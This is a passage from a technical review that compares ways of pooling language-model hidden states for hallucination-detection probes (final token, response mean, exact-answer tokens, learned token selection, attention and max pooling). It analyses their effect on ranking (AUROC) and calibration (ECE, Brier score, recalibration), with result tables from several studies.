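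The probe uses the hidden states of an observer, a separate model from the one that wrote the response. The observer processes the documents, the question and the finished response without generating any text. Rathmayr and colleagues tried four observers, averaged each one's states at a middle layer over the response tokens, and fitted a logistic regression to the averages. They left out the document and question tokens because those are the same for faithful and unfaithful responses to the same passage.

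They compared this mean with the second-last response token and the last prompt token, the two positions that Kossen and colleagues used for semantic entropy probes. The figures are AUROC, with each readout at its own best layer:

| Observer | Response mean | Second-last response token | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.733 | 0.632 | 0.524 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | 0.655 | 0.523 |
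| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.803 | 0.703 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.785 | 0.685 | 0.523 |

The mean outperformed the second-last token by 0.100 to 0.123, and by at least 0.070 in each of the 28 combinations of layer and observer. If scores are normally distributed, the separation is about 0.5 to 0.75 for the second-last token and about 0.9 to 1.2 for the mean. The labels in this task favour averaging because a response counts as positive if it contains a single unsupported phrase, and that phrase is often far from the end. The comparison does not include the very last token.

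The source of the labels used for these figures is less clear. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their main probes on 15,090 RAGTruth responses with human labels, but they describe the data for this comparison only as 5,000 training samples. The natural reading is that these also come from RAGTruth, but the near-chance result at the last prompt token is hard to reconcile with that. RAGTruth's test set has three tasks of equal size, and the share of hallucinated responses ranges from 17.8 to 64.3 per cent between them. Knowing only the task would give an AUROC of about 0.73 on that set, and a probe should easily be able to tell summarisation from question answering using the state at the end of the prompt.

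The 5,000 samples may therefore have had a different mix of tasks or different labels. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained some probes on question-answering data without documents, labeled by word overlap with a reference answer. If the comparison used such data, its margin may not hold for human labels of unsupported text.

On the RAGTruth test set, the averaged probes reached AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. They needed some protection against overfitting to do so, because averaging cancels noise within a response but not chance differences between responses. Without that protection, a probe on the full mean vector of the 14-billion-parameter observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training responses and 0.801 on the test set. Reducing the vector to 512 components raised the test AUROC to 0.894, and stronger regularization worked about as well. Rathmayr and colleagues report no test-set results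 for the single-token readouts, so it is unknown how much averaging helps with 15,090 examples and protection against overfitting.

The averaged probes were fairly well calibrated on the test set as a whole, with an ECE of 0.073 to 0.088, but the ECE was as high as 0.121 within single tasks. Some of this error may come from the training loss, which gave hallucinated and faithful responses equal total weight, although only 34.9 per cent of the test responses are hallucinated. Kyriakou and colleagues' loss weighted correct and wrong answers in the same way.

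The default threshold of 0.5 worked much less well where hallucinations were rare. For the two of six generators that hallucinated in about a tenth of their responses, the probe's F1 score (a measure of both missed hallucinations and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) was about 0.40, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 overall.

These calibration figures don't show which readout is better calibrated, because Rathmayr and colleagues give no ECE for the single-token probes. Better ranking doesn't guarantee better calibration. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), probes that combined tokens with learned weights ranked forecasts well but were persistently overconfident.

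### The observer judges another model's text

An observer's probability and the confidence of the model that wrote the response are different quantities. Suppose the model gave two dates almost equal probability and sampled one. Its hidden states before the date may reflect that uncertainty, but the observer has only the sampled date and the documents to compare it with. The observer also estimates whether the documents support the response, rather than whether it is correct, and a fully supported response can still be wrong if the documents are wrong.

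An observer model processes text that it might never have written, and each surprising word can leave a trace in its hidden states. A model's own answers contain fewer surprises, since it mostly picks tokens to which it assigns high probability. Evidence of a mistake may therefore be spread over more tokens in an observer than in the model that wrote the answer, which would favour averaging. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test the writers' own states under the same conditions.

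*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) probed the states of models that wrote the RAGTruth responses, including Mistral-7B-Instruct, and found only a weak signal. Linear probes reached 0.543 to 0.574, and a recurrent network, which processes the states in sequence, reached 0.631 to 0.637. On Mistral's responses, the averaged probe with the 14-billion-parameter observer reached 0.886. The two results are hard to compare because the Mistral probes joined states from four evenly spaced layers, while Rathmayr and colleagues chose a single layer by cross-validation.

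Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison by training the same kind of classifier on either the writer's states or another model's. Across three text-generation tasks and three writers, the other model's states gave the better AUROC in four of the nine cases. For LLaMA2-7B's answers to TriviaQA, Gemma-7B's states reached 0.925 and LLaMA2-7B's own reached 0.897. For LLaMA3-8B's answers, the other model's states reached 0.843 and LLaMA3-8B's own reached 0.874. Another model's states can therefore work about as well as the writer's, but these classifiers used states from the last tokens, so the experiment cannot show whether averaging helps both equally.

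Liu and colleagues' work also predates Rathmayr and colleagues' statement that they knew of no earlier probe on a model that did not write the response. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) predates that statement too, and used a linear probe on an observer model to detect text that conflicts with its context.

Such a probe may not be comparing the response with the documents. Magata and Shimomura, in *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, point out that a probe can separate grounded answers from hallucinated ones without using the documents, and they test for this by giving the model the answer alone, the question and answer, or the documents, question and answer. A probe on the response mean can easily pick up shortcuts, because the mean retains whatever the tokens share, such as topic and style.

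Rathmayr and colleagues' results show some signs of this. Their best probe's AUROC falls from 0.894 to 0.859 when they calculate it within each task and average the three results, so part of the probe's success comes from telling the tasks apart. Response length plays a smaller role. Length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664, but the probe still reaches 0.881 among responses of similar length.

### Mathematical answers

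The final token does better on mathematics. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) compared the two readouts on Qwen3 models, with results averaged over five mathematical datasets and five training runs:

| Model and measure | Last token | Response mean | Both, joined end to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AUROC | 0.900 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| Qwen3-14B, AUROC | 0.898 | 0.869 | 0.897 |
| Qwen3-8B, ECE | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
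| Qwen3-14B, ECE | 0.087 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

The last token ranked answers better than the mean by 0.029 on both models. Calibration was almost the same on the smaller model, but the mean was worse by 0.017 on the larger one.

The signal-and-noise model gives a plausible reason. An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of about 1.8, far above the 0.5 in the illustration. To match a final token that good, the mean of a 40-token answer would need signal in 26 tokens. Mathematical solutions usually end with the result, so the final state comes just after the part that determines whether the answer is right. Much of the derivation before it consists of symbols and connecting words that may carry little signal. Similarly, when *ICR Probe* (2025) scored tokens one by one, its probe worked on key tokens, such as the digits of a date, but was less reliable on frequent words with little content.

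Joining the last state to the mean gave nearly the same AUROC as the last state alone, and the lowest ECE on the larger model. The mean may therefore help calibration even where it ranks answers less well. But the gain in ECE was only 0.005, and on the smaller model the joined readout was slightly worse than the last token.

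## The case for choosing or weighting the tokens

Final-token and mean readouts follow fixed rules, regardless of where an answer states its result. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney, a harbour city on the east coast", the mistake is "Sydney". A final-token readout uses the state at or after "coast", and a mean gives most of its weight to the other words. The alternative is to find the tokens that determine whether the answer is right, or train the probe to find them.

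### Exact-answer tokens

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, call the deciding tokens exact-answer tokens. A token belongs to the exact answer if changing it would change whether the answer is correct, ignoring what the model writes afterwards. In the sentence above, the exact answer is "Sydney". To locate these tokens, they showed an instruction-tuned model a few examples and had it extract the answer from each response. They used the definition itself only to check results by hand.

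They trained linear probes at several positions in unrestricted responses from four models on ten datasets, and used validation data to choose the best layer for each position. The table gives AUROC for two of the models on three datasets. Winobias tests whether gender stereotypes mislead a model about who a pronoun refers to.

| Model and data | End of prompt | Second-last token | Last token | Exact answer |
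|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

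The exact answer gives the best result in every row. Its advantage over the last token ranges from 0.02 to 0.18 and averages 0.11.

When the exact answer had several tokens, the last one worked better than the first, and the token right after the answer worked about as well as the last. Causal attention explains this. If the model writes "Canberra" in two pieces, the state at the first piece cannot depend on the second, but the states at the second piece and the token after it can draw on the whole name.

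Choosing the right tokens can help even without a probe. One simple confidence measure is the lowest logit in the response, meaning the lowest raw score the model gave to any token it wrote. When Orgad and colleagues restricted this measure to the tokens of the exact answer, its AUROC on Llama 3's math answers rose from 0.75 to 0.89, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the last token. On Winobias, the restriction didn't help either model.

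They also followed the signal through the response. It was strong just after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer and rose again near the end, though to a lower level. This fits the idea that the closing tokens partly summarize the response. It also suggests that tokens outside the exact answer carry some signal, so averaging might work better than expected given how few tokens determine the answer. The comparison doesn't include an averaged hidden state, so it is evidence against using the final token but not against averaging.

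Free text is harder because it may have no single exact answer. In a 100-word summary, changing any of dozens of tokens could introduce a mistake. Orgad and colleagues studied only questions with clear reference answers and left open-ended tasks to later work. Even a short response can contain two candidate answers or switch answers halfway through. Extracting the answer also takes an extra model call, and the probe reads the wrong state whenever extraction fails.

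*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* objects that locating the exact answer requires the reference answer, which isn't available when the probe is in use. A language model could in principle extract the answer without the reference. But if training uses a text search for the reference to locate correct answers and a language model to locate wrong ones, the selected token positions may differ systematically between the two groups, and the probe could learn that difference instead of correctness.

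### When the model keeps writing

*Automatic Layer Selection* reads the hidden state at the end of the first sentence, which takes less compute than extracting the exact answer and avoids whatever the model writes afterwards. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct named the Ozark Mountains and repeated itself up to the 30-token limit. Another answer began with "No" and ended with "So the answer is yes". In a third, the model gave an author's date of birth and moved on to her books. The last hidden state in these responses comes from a repetition, a contradiction or a half-finished sentence.

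A short program finds the first full stop that isn't part of a decimal, an abbreviation or an initial. The probe is a small neural network trained on 9,000 answers per dataset. These are the AUROCs averaged over five question-answering datasets:

| Model | Last token | End of first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.725 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.853 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 0.790 | 0.858 |
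| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.754 | 0.834 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.706 | 0.786 |

The gain is 0.150 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 0.016 for Mistral, which usually stopped after one sentence, so the two positions were nearly the same. The benefit therefore depends on how reliably a model stops. A chat model that ends its answers properly would probably gain about as little as Mistral.

Some of the improvement may have nothing to do with hidden states. Predictive entropy uses only the model's token probabilities over several sampled answers. Cutting every answer after its first sentence raised its score from 0.582 to 0.764 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a larger gain than the probe's. Shorter answers are also easier to grade, since an answer containing "No" followed by "yes" has no clear label. If the shortened answers received new labels, the comparison changed both the labels and the token position.

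The rule fails when the first sentence doesn't contain the answer, as in a step-by-step solution or a reply that opens with "Good question." The paper tests the rule on short factual answers and uses the last token in its experiments on summaries. It doesn't test averaging, but cites research on text embeddings in which the mean did worse than the last token.

### Learning to select tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, let the detector choose the tokens. Their method, HaMI, needs a label only for the response as a whole. It relies on multiple-instance learning, which treats each response as a bag of tokens. The method assumes that a wrong response contains a few bad tokens and that a correct response contains none. Training repeats four steps:

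1. A small neural network f gives every token a hallucination score, f(h_t).
2. In each response of T tokens, the method selects the k tokens with the highest scores. It sets k to one tenth of T, rounded down, plus one, so it selects 1 token out of 7 and 5 out of 40.
3. It averages the selected scores to get one score S for the response.
4. It adjusts the network to raise S for wrong responses and lower it for correct ones.

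The main loss for a pair of responses is

loss = 1 − S_wrong + S_correct

Suppose "Sydney" scores 0.9 and the other six tokens of the wrong answer score less. In the correct answer, the highest score is 0.3, at "Canberra". With k = 1, the loss is 1 − 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4. Training raises the score of "Sydney" and lowers the score of "Canberra". Once "Canberra" falls below another token in the correct answer, that token is selected instead and training lowers its score too. The network therefore learns to give low scores throughout correct answers without any token-level labels.

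A second loss, (f(h_t) − f(h_{t−1}))², penalises differences between neighbouring scores. It discourages isolated spikes, but it also spreads a high score from the mistake to the words around it. Niu and colleagues accept this and note that the selected tokens can be near the exact answer rather than on it.

They compared the selection with three fixed positions, on two models and two datasets:

| AUROC | First token | Second-last token | Last token | HaMI's selection |
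|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.826 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, TriviaQA | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, SQuAD | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.837 |

Niu and colleagues describe the average gains as 2 per cent over the last token, 4 per cent over the second-last and 6 per cent over the first. In AUROC, the gains are 0.018, 0.038 and 0.049. The test sets had about 400 answers, so each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The gain over the last token is small relative to that error, but it is positive in all four rows.

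Answers averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so any mistake was usually close to the last token. Niu and colleagues argue that selecting tokens helps more as answers get longer, but their figures support this only loosely. The gain over using the last token is smallest for the shortest answers, but it is largest for answers averaging 13.5 tokens, not for the longest, which average 17.5.

HaMI's main results also depend on a second component, which scales each hidden state by how consistently the model answers when asked several times. Adding it raised AUROC by an average of 0.033 across the same four combinations, a larger gain than selecting tokens gave over using the last token. But it requires generating several answers, and probes are meant to avoid that extra computation.

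HaMI's loss is poorly suited to calibration. Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1, training uses equal numbers of wrong and correct answers, and 70 per cent of the answers with a given kind of hidden state are wrong. The main loss keeps falling as the score for these answers rises, so it is lowest at a score of 1 instead of 0.7. HaMI's scores may rank answers well, but they would need recalibration before anyone could treat them as probabilities.

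### Attention pooling

HaMI either selects a token or ignores it. Attention pooling gives every token a weight and learns the weights together with the probe:

s_t = u · h_t

a_t = exp(s_t) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

h_pool = Σ_t a_t h_t

The vector u has one learned number per dimension of the hidden state. The second line, a softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The third line averages the states using those weights.

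If u is zero, all the scores are equal, every weight is 1/T and h_pool is the plain mean. As one token's score rises further above all the others, its weight approaches 1 and h_pool approaches that token's state. Training can therefore settle on a weighting anywhere between the plain mean and a single token.

For a linear probe, the result is a weighted average of the per-token scores. Take the seven-token Sydney answer again, with six tokens scoring +1 for correctness and "Sydney" scoring −6:

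| Margin of "Sydney" in s_t | Weight on "Sydney" | Probe score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain mean) | 0.14 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1.79 | 0.50 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.96 | −5.7 | 0.003 |
| unlimited (single token) | 1 | −6 | 0.002 |

The attention vector u determines how much each token counts, and the probe's weights w determine whether it counts for or against the answer. HaMI uses one network for both, so it always selects the tokens that look most wrong. Because u and w are separate, attention can also give a high weight to a token that is strong evidence the answer is right.

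In the limiting case, the readout uses only the token with the highest score, which may not be the last. It matches a final-token readout only if u gives the last token the highest score in every response. This is easy if the last token has a recognisable hidden state, as an end-of-sequence token does, and harder if the response can end on any token.

Some versions cannot come close to putting all the weight on one token. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) uses s_t = tanh(u · h_t), which keeps every score between −1 and 1. No weight can then be more than e² ≈ 7.4 times another, so a single token among 40 gets at most 16 per cent of the weight.

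Their probes classify text by toxicity and sentiment instead of estimating confidence. With Llama 3.2 3B on ToxicChat, a set of user messages labelled for toxicity, the F1 score was 0.735 for plain pooling, 0.805 for this kind of attention and 0.845 for a much larger multi-head version. The order was the same on two other models. But the probes applied each method across layers as well as tokens, so the gains can't be attributed to the choice of tokens alone.

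*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025) applies attention across layers only. The method takes the last response token's state at every layer, shrinks each to 128 numbers and feeds the resulting sequence to a small transformer. When trained on the most probable answers, this probe beat a linear probe on the final layer by 0.001 to 0.025 in average AUROC on five models. The final layer is a weak baseline, as the earlier results by layer showed.

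In a further test on Llama 7B, a linear classifier on all the shrunken layer vectors joined end to end did slightly better than attention. It scored 0.827 against 0.820 on TriviaQA and 0.870 against 0.866 on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The benefit on familiar data seems to come from using several layers, with attention adding little.

### Max pooling and outliers

Max pooling keeps only the highest value. In Meyoyan and Del Corro's version, it takes the maximum of each dimension separately:

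h_max[j] = max over t of h_t[j]

Taking the maximum of each hidden-state dimension across tokens can combine values from many tokens into a vector that matches no single token's hidden state. The alternative, scoring each token and keeping the highest score, suits datasets such as RAGTruth, where a single phrase can determine the label.

The weakness of using the maximum score is that one odd token can determine the result. Suppose a rare symbol raises one token's wrongness score by 8 in a 40-token response. The mean rises by 0.2, but the maximum can rise by up to 8. HaMI's average over the top five tokens is a compromise between the two and can rise by at most 1.6.

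The maximum also tends to grow with length. If the scores are independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum is 1.5 for 10 tokens, 2.2 for 40 and 3.0 for 400, so a threshold that works on short answers will flag too many long ones. HaMI is less affected because its k grows with response length. Under the same assumption, the expected average of its selected scores rises only from about 1.6 at 40 tokens to 1.7 at 400.

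HaluProbe, the framework in *What are Models Thinking about?*, includes two rules that are more likely to wrongly flag a correct response the longer it is. One applies the classifier to every token and the other to sliding windows of several tokens, and both flag the whole response if any token or window is flagged. For tokens, this amounts to comparing the highest score with a threshold. If the classifier wrongly flags 1 per cent of good tokens, independently of each other, it will wrongly flag 33 per cent of correct 40-token responses and 98 per cent of correct 400-token ones. Windows smooth out some single-token noise before classification, but a long response still has many windows that could be wrongly flagged.

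Suresh and colleagues found that taking the maximum across layers was the worst way to combine them, with an AUROC of 0.774 on TriviaQA compared with 0.820 for attention. This shows how much information the maximum can discard, but it doesn't test max pooling over the tokens of a response, because layers and tokens vary in different ways.

### What the flexibility costs

Attention pooling at a single layer adds few parameters. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe has 4,096 weights and the vector u adds another 4,096. HaMI's network has about a million weights, and Meyoyan and Del Corro's multi-head probe for Llama 3.2 3B has 35 million. Larger probes can fit more accidental patterns, and a probe that learns both which tokens to weight and how to classify the response has only one label per response to learn from. HaMI worked with about 1,900 training responses per dataset,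 and changing the size of its network made little difference, so learned selection doesn't always need a large dataset.

Keeping every token's hidden state takes much more storage than keeping one final-token or averaged state per response. At two bytes per number, one 4,096-dimensional state takes 8 kilobytes, so keeping one state for each of 2,000 training responses at one layer takes 16 megabytes. Keeping every token's state takes 655 megabytes if the responses have 40 tokens each and 6.6 gigabytes if they have 400. For the 400-token responses, keeping all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 210 gigabytes.

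This burden arises mainly in training. In use, software can avoid storing the individual states by keeping two running totals, Σ exp(s_t) h_t and Σ exp(s_t), and dividing the first by the second when the response ends.

The more serious risk is that the probe learns features of one dataset. If every training answer follows the words "The answer is", the probe may learn to attend to that phrase and fail on answers without it. Exact-answer tokens carry a related risk, because their hidden states depend on which answer was given. In a sentiment task with two possible answers, a probe could learn only that "negative" is wrong more often than "positive".

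Orgad and colleagues tested their probes across all ten datasets and found that they transferred mainly between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Between other tasks, the probes rarely beat a baseline that needs no training, the lowest logit within the exact answer. Niu and colleagues found better transfer with HaMI, but only between four sets of questions with short factual answers.

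## How the readout changes measured calibration

Changing the readout affects how well a probe's score separates right answers from wrong ones. It also affects how accurately the sigmoid turns that score into a probability. ECE measures only the accuracy of the probabilities, whereas the Brier score depends on both. If π is the share of correct answers among those with stated probability p, then

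Brier = mean of (p − π)² + mean of π(1 − π)

Replacing each p with the matching π removes the (p − π)² term. The remaining term, π(1 − π), is small only if the score separates correct answers from incorrect ones well.

Suppose readout A sorts answers into two equal groups, of which 90 and 10 per cent are right. Readout B's groups are 60 and 40 per cent right. A exaggerates its probabilities and B does not:

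| Readout | Stated confidences | Share right | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.098 | 0.90 |
| A, corrected | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.240 | 0.60 |

Uncorrected A has a higher ECE than B but is far more useful, because A's probabilities are easy to correct and no correction can make B separate correct answers from incorrect ones as well as A does.

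### Recalibration

Recalibration makes this kind of correction with a function fitted on answers that the probe has not trained on. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives the two most common functions, where z is the probe's logit:

temperature scaling: p = σ(z / β), with β > 0

Platt scaling: p = σ(a·z + b)

Researchers choose β, or a and b, to minimise the cross-entropy loss on the held-out answers. As long as a is positive, neither function changes the order of the answers, so AUROC stays the same, while ECE can fall substantially. Recalibration may therefore remove a gap in ECE between two readouts, but not a gap in AUROC.

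Temperature scaling corrects logits that are uniformly too large or too small. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right 73 per cent of the time, the logit is 3 but should be 1, and dividing by β = 3 corrects it. But temperature scaling leaves a logit of 0 unchanged, so it can never move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) shows the effect of this limit on confidence that models state in words. On the ARC question set, the small model Gemma3-1B had an ECE of 0.687, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.262 and Platt scaling to 0.030. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026), ECE was up to 0.19 higher with temperature scaling than with Platt scaling.

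Probes trained with extra weight on rare correct answers need the constant b to offset the resulting increase in the logit. For example, Kyriakou and colleagues gave correct French answers a 4.6-fold weight, which adds ln 4.6 = 1.52 to the logit. Setting b to −1.52 removes this increase.

A third method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never decreases. It is more flexible, but it gives neighbouring scores the same probability, and these ties can change AUROC slightly. In *Provable Limits*, it reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels from 20.2 to 5.3, while Platt scaling kept them all.

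Recalibration needs its own labelled answers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) fits the correction on half of its held-out medical questions and measures ECE on the other half. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, Platt scaling becomes calibrated as the held-out set grows, even for classifiers with very many input dimensions. Most probes are classifiers of this kind, with thousands of weights and often fewer training answers than weights.

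*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) shows how recalibration can change a comparison of confidence measures. Before Platt scaling, two hidden-state probes matched or beat every measure taken from the model's output. After scaling, one output-based measure had the lowest ECE. The linear probe still had the lowest Brier score, 0.184 compared with 0.187 for that measure, so the two were nearly equal overall. The multilayer probe had a lower ECE than the linear probe before scaling, but the linear probe had the lower Brier score both before and after.

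### How answer length can distort the probabilities

Averaging removes more noise from a long answer than from a short one, so the same mean score can deserve different confidences at different lengths. The signal-and-noise model shows how large the effect could be. Let every token carry the signal, so that correct and wrong answers differ by 1 in mean score at any length, and let the noise at each token have a variance of 1 and a correlation of r = 0.1 with the noise at any other token. The variance of the mean is then

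5 tokens: (1 + 4 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.28

40 tokens: (1 + 39 × 0.1) / 40 = 0.1225

If the noise is normal and half the answers are right, Bayes' rule gives the true probability that an answer is correct:

p = σ(m / v)

Here m is the distance of the mean score above the midpoint between the two classes, and v is the variance of the noise. At m = 0.25, a five-token answer has a σ(0.25 / 0.28) = 71 per cent chance of being right. For a 40-token answer with the same score, it is σ(0.25 / 0.1225) = 88.5 per cent. A probe trained at one length learns the wrong slope for the other:

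| Trained on | Tested on | Stated at m = 0.25 | True at m = 0.25 | Average error over all scores | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 5 tokens | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 5 tokens | 40 tokens | 0.71 | 0.885 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 40 tokens | 40 tokens | 0.885 | 0.885 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 40 tokens | 5 tokens | 0.885 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The probe trained on short answers ranks long answers more accurately than short ones, but its calibration error rises from 0 on short answers to 0.10 on long ones. Its confidence on long answers is too moderate on both sides of the midpoint. At m = −0.25, for example, its confidence is 0.29 when the true value is 0.115. The probe trained on long answers is overconfident on short ones.

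Dividing the logits by 0.1225 / 0.28 = 0.44 would correct the probabilities for 40-token answers. If the test set mixes lengths, no single temperature is right for all of them, so the correction has to depend on length. A final-token readout avoids this problem because the noise at one token doesn't shrink as the answer grows, though the last state might change with length for other reasons.

The direction of the error depends on which tokens carry the signal. Suppose four tokens carry it, whatever the answer's length, and the two classes are the same distance on either side of a fixed midpoint. The averages for right and wrong answers then differ by 0.8 when answers have five tokens, but by 0.1 when they have 40. At m = 0.25, a probe trained on the short answers gives 67 per cent, while the true figure for a long answer is 55 per cent, so the probe is now overconfident on long answers instead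 of underconfident.

A difference in accuracy can also hide the effect. If only 30 per cent of the long answers are right, the true figure at m = 0.25 in the spread-signal case falls from 88.5 to 77 per cent, much closer to the stated 71.

No published experiment seems to train an averaged probe on short answers and measure its calibration on long ones. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's answers to TriviaQA, using the hidden state of a single token between the model's reasoning and its answer. On new TriviaQA questions, the probe had an ECE of 0.015. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, its AUROC was still 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. Its Brier score on MATH-500 was 0.236, far worse than the 0.053 it would get by always predicting the model's overall accuracy.

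Xi and colleagues attribute the failure to accuracy, which was 0.73 on TriviaQA and 0.94 on MATH-500. Their own figures suggest that this explains only a small part of it. For a well-calibrated probe, the mean confidence on correct and wrong answers follows from the accuracy and the Brier score:

correct answers: (0.729 − 0.081) / 0.729 = 0.89

wrong answers: 0.081 / 0.271 = 0.30

If these averages had carried over to MATH-500, the mean confidence would have been 0.86 and the ECE about 0.09. Most of the 0.398 must therefore come from a change in the hidden states. Longer reasoning and the change from trivia to mathematics may each have contributed, but the experiment can't separate their effects.

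### The last token and the mean on mathematics

The most direct evidence on calibration comes from *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, the source of the earlier comparison on mathematical answers. Its method, CoCal, trains a probe on answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning, when a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. Reinforcement learning ran for 120 steps, with eight responses to each of 256 problems per step, or 245,760 responses in all. CoCal trained the probe on these responses in the order the model produced them, so the data included many mistakes from early in the model's training.

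The probe is a neural network with four hidden layers. Its input comes from the language model's final layer and excludes the prompt tokens. It includes the end-of-sequence token, so "last token" here means that token, not the full stop before it. The readouts are the last token's state, the mean state over the response, or the two concatenated.

The averaged hidden state ranked answers less well than the last token's on both models, but its calibration was clearly worse only on Qwen3-14B. ECE there was 0.104 for the average, 0.087 for the last token, and 0.082 for the two joined.

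The ECE differences are also fragile. Each figure is an unweighted average over five datasets, although two contain only 30 problems and one contains 500. The 0.017 gap between the last token and the mean on Qwen3-14B could come from a change of 0.085 on one small dataset. The comparison uses raw probabilities, so Platt scaling might have removed the gap.

Results for the joined readout on Qwen3-8B show where much of the error comes from. ECE can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy:

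| Dataset | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 0.843 | 0.860 | −0.017 | 0.038 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.505 | 0.473 | +0.032 | 0.102 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.456 | 0.347 | +0.109 | 0.147 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.740 | 0.858 | −0.118 | 0.118 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.676 | 0.651 | +0.025 | 0.077 |

The absolute differences average 0.060, which accounts for well over half of the mean ECE of 0.096. On AMC 2023, a set of high-school competition problems, the whole error comes from underconfidence. On the harder AIME 2025, the probe is overconfident. A single Platt correction fitted on all five datasets together couldn't fix both, because it would have to raise confidence on AMC 2023 and lower it on AIME 2025.

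Response length could also affect calibration. The training responses had a limit of 3,000 tokens, and the researchers discarded any that reached it. On the AIME and AMC problems, the model could write up to 16,384 tokens, so the probe may have been applied to means over much longer texts than those in its training data. The spread-signal model predicts that confidences on such texts will be too moderate. This would look like overconfidence where most answers are wrong, as on AIME 2025, and underconfidence where most are right, as on AMC 2023. The table fits this prediction, but the datasets also differ in difficulty, and the readout comparison gives only averages over all five.

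Other choices affected ECE at least as much as the readout did. Training the same network on the same number of new responses from the finished model, instead of responses from throughout the model's training, raised ECE on Qwen3-8B from 0.096 to 0.120. ECE also depended on the layer. With the joined readout, it was lowest at layer 30 of the smaller model and layer 38 of the larger one, counting from zero, while AUROC peaked at layers 35 and 27, respectively. Researchers who choose the layer by AUROC may therefore report a higher ECE than the same readout could achieve at another layer.

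CoCal also offers a comparison between a probe at the end of the prompt and one that uses the finished response. On Qwen3-8B:

| Position | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, factual questions | AUROC, factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.124 | 0.785 | 0.268 | 0.650 |
| After the answer | 0.103 | 0.884 | 0.104 | 0.725 |

The probe after the answer is better on every measure, particularly on the factual questions, which neither probe had trained on. The researchers warn that access to the answer is not the only difference between the two. The probe before the answer was trained to predict the share of the eight responses to the question that were correct. The probe after it was trained to predict that share for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The prompt states also came from copies of the model saved at steps 40, 80 and 120, not from the exact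 version that wrote each response. The later probe used both the mean of the response's hidden states and a final state. But in new languages, Kyriakou and colleagues' probes were on average better calibrated before the answer, so neither position is always better.

### Other comparisons

Few other studies compare readouts on ECE or Brier score. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which uses probes to detect errors, found peak AUROCs on Qwen2.5-3B of 0.991 for the last token and 0.986 for the mean. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found a higher AUROC for the mean over the answer than for the last prompt token on financial questions. AUROC measures ranking, so these differences are weak evidence of which readout gives better probabilities.

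On reasoning traces, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* offers a comparison between ways of pooling. Its models reason at length and then predict the outcome of a real event. Besides the mean and attention pooling, the researchers tried covariance pooling:

pooled state = (1/N) (XL)ᵀ(XR)

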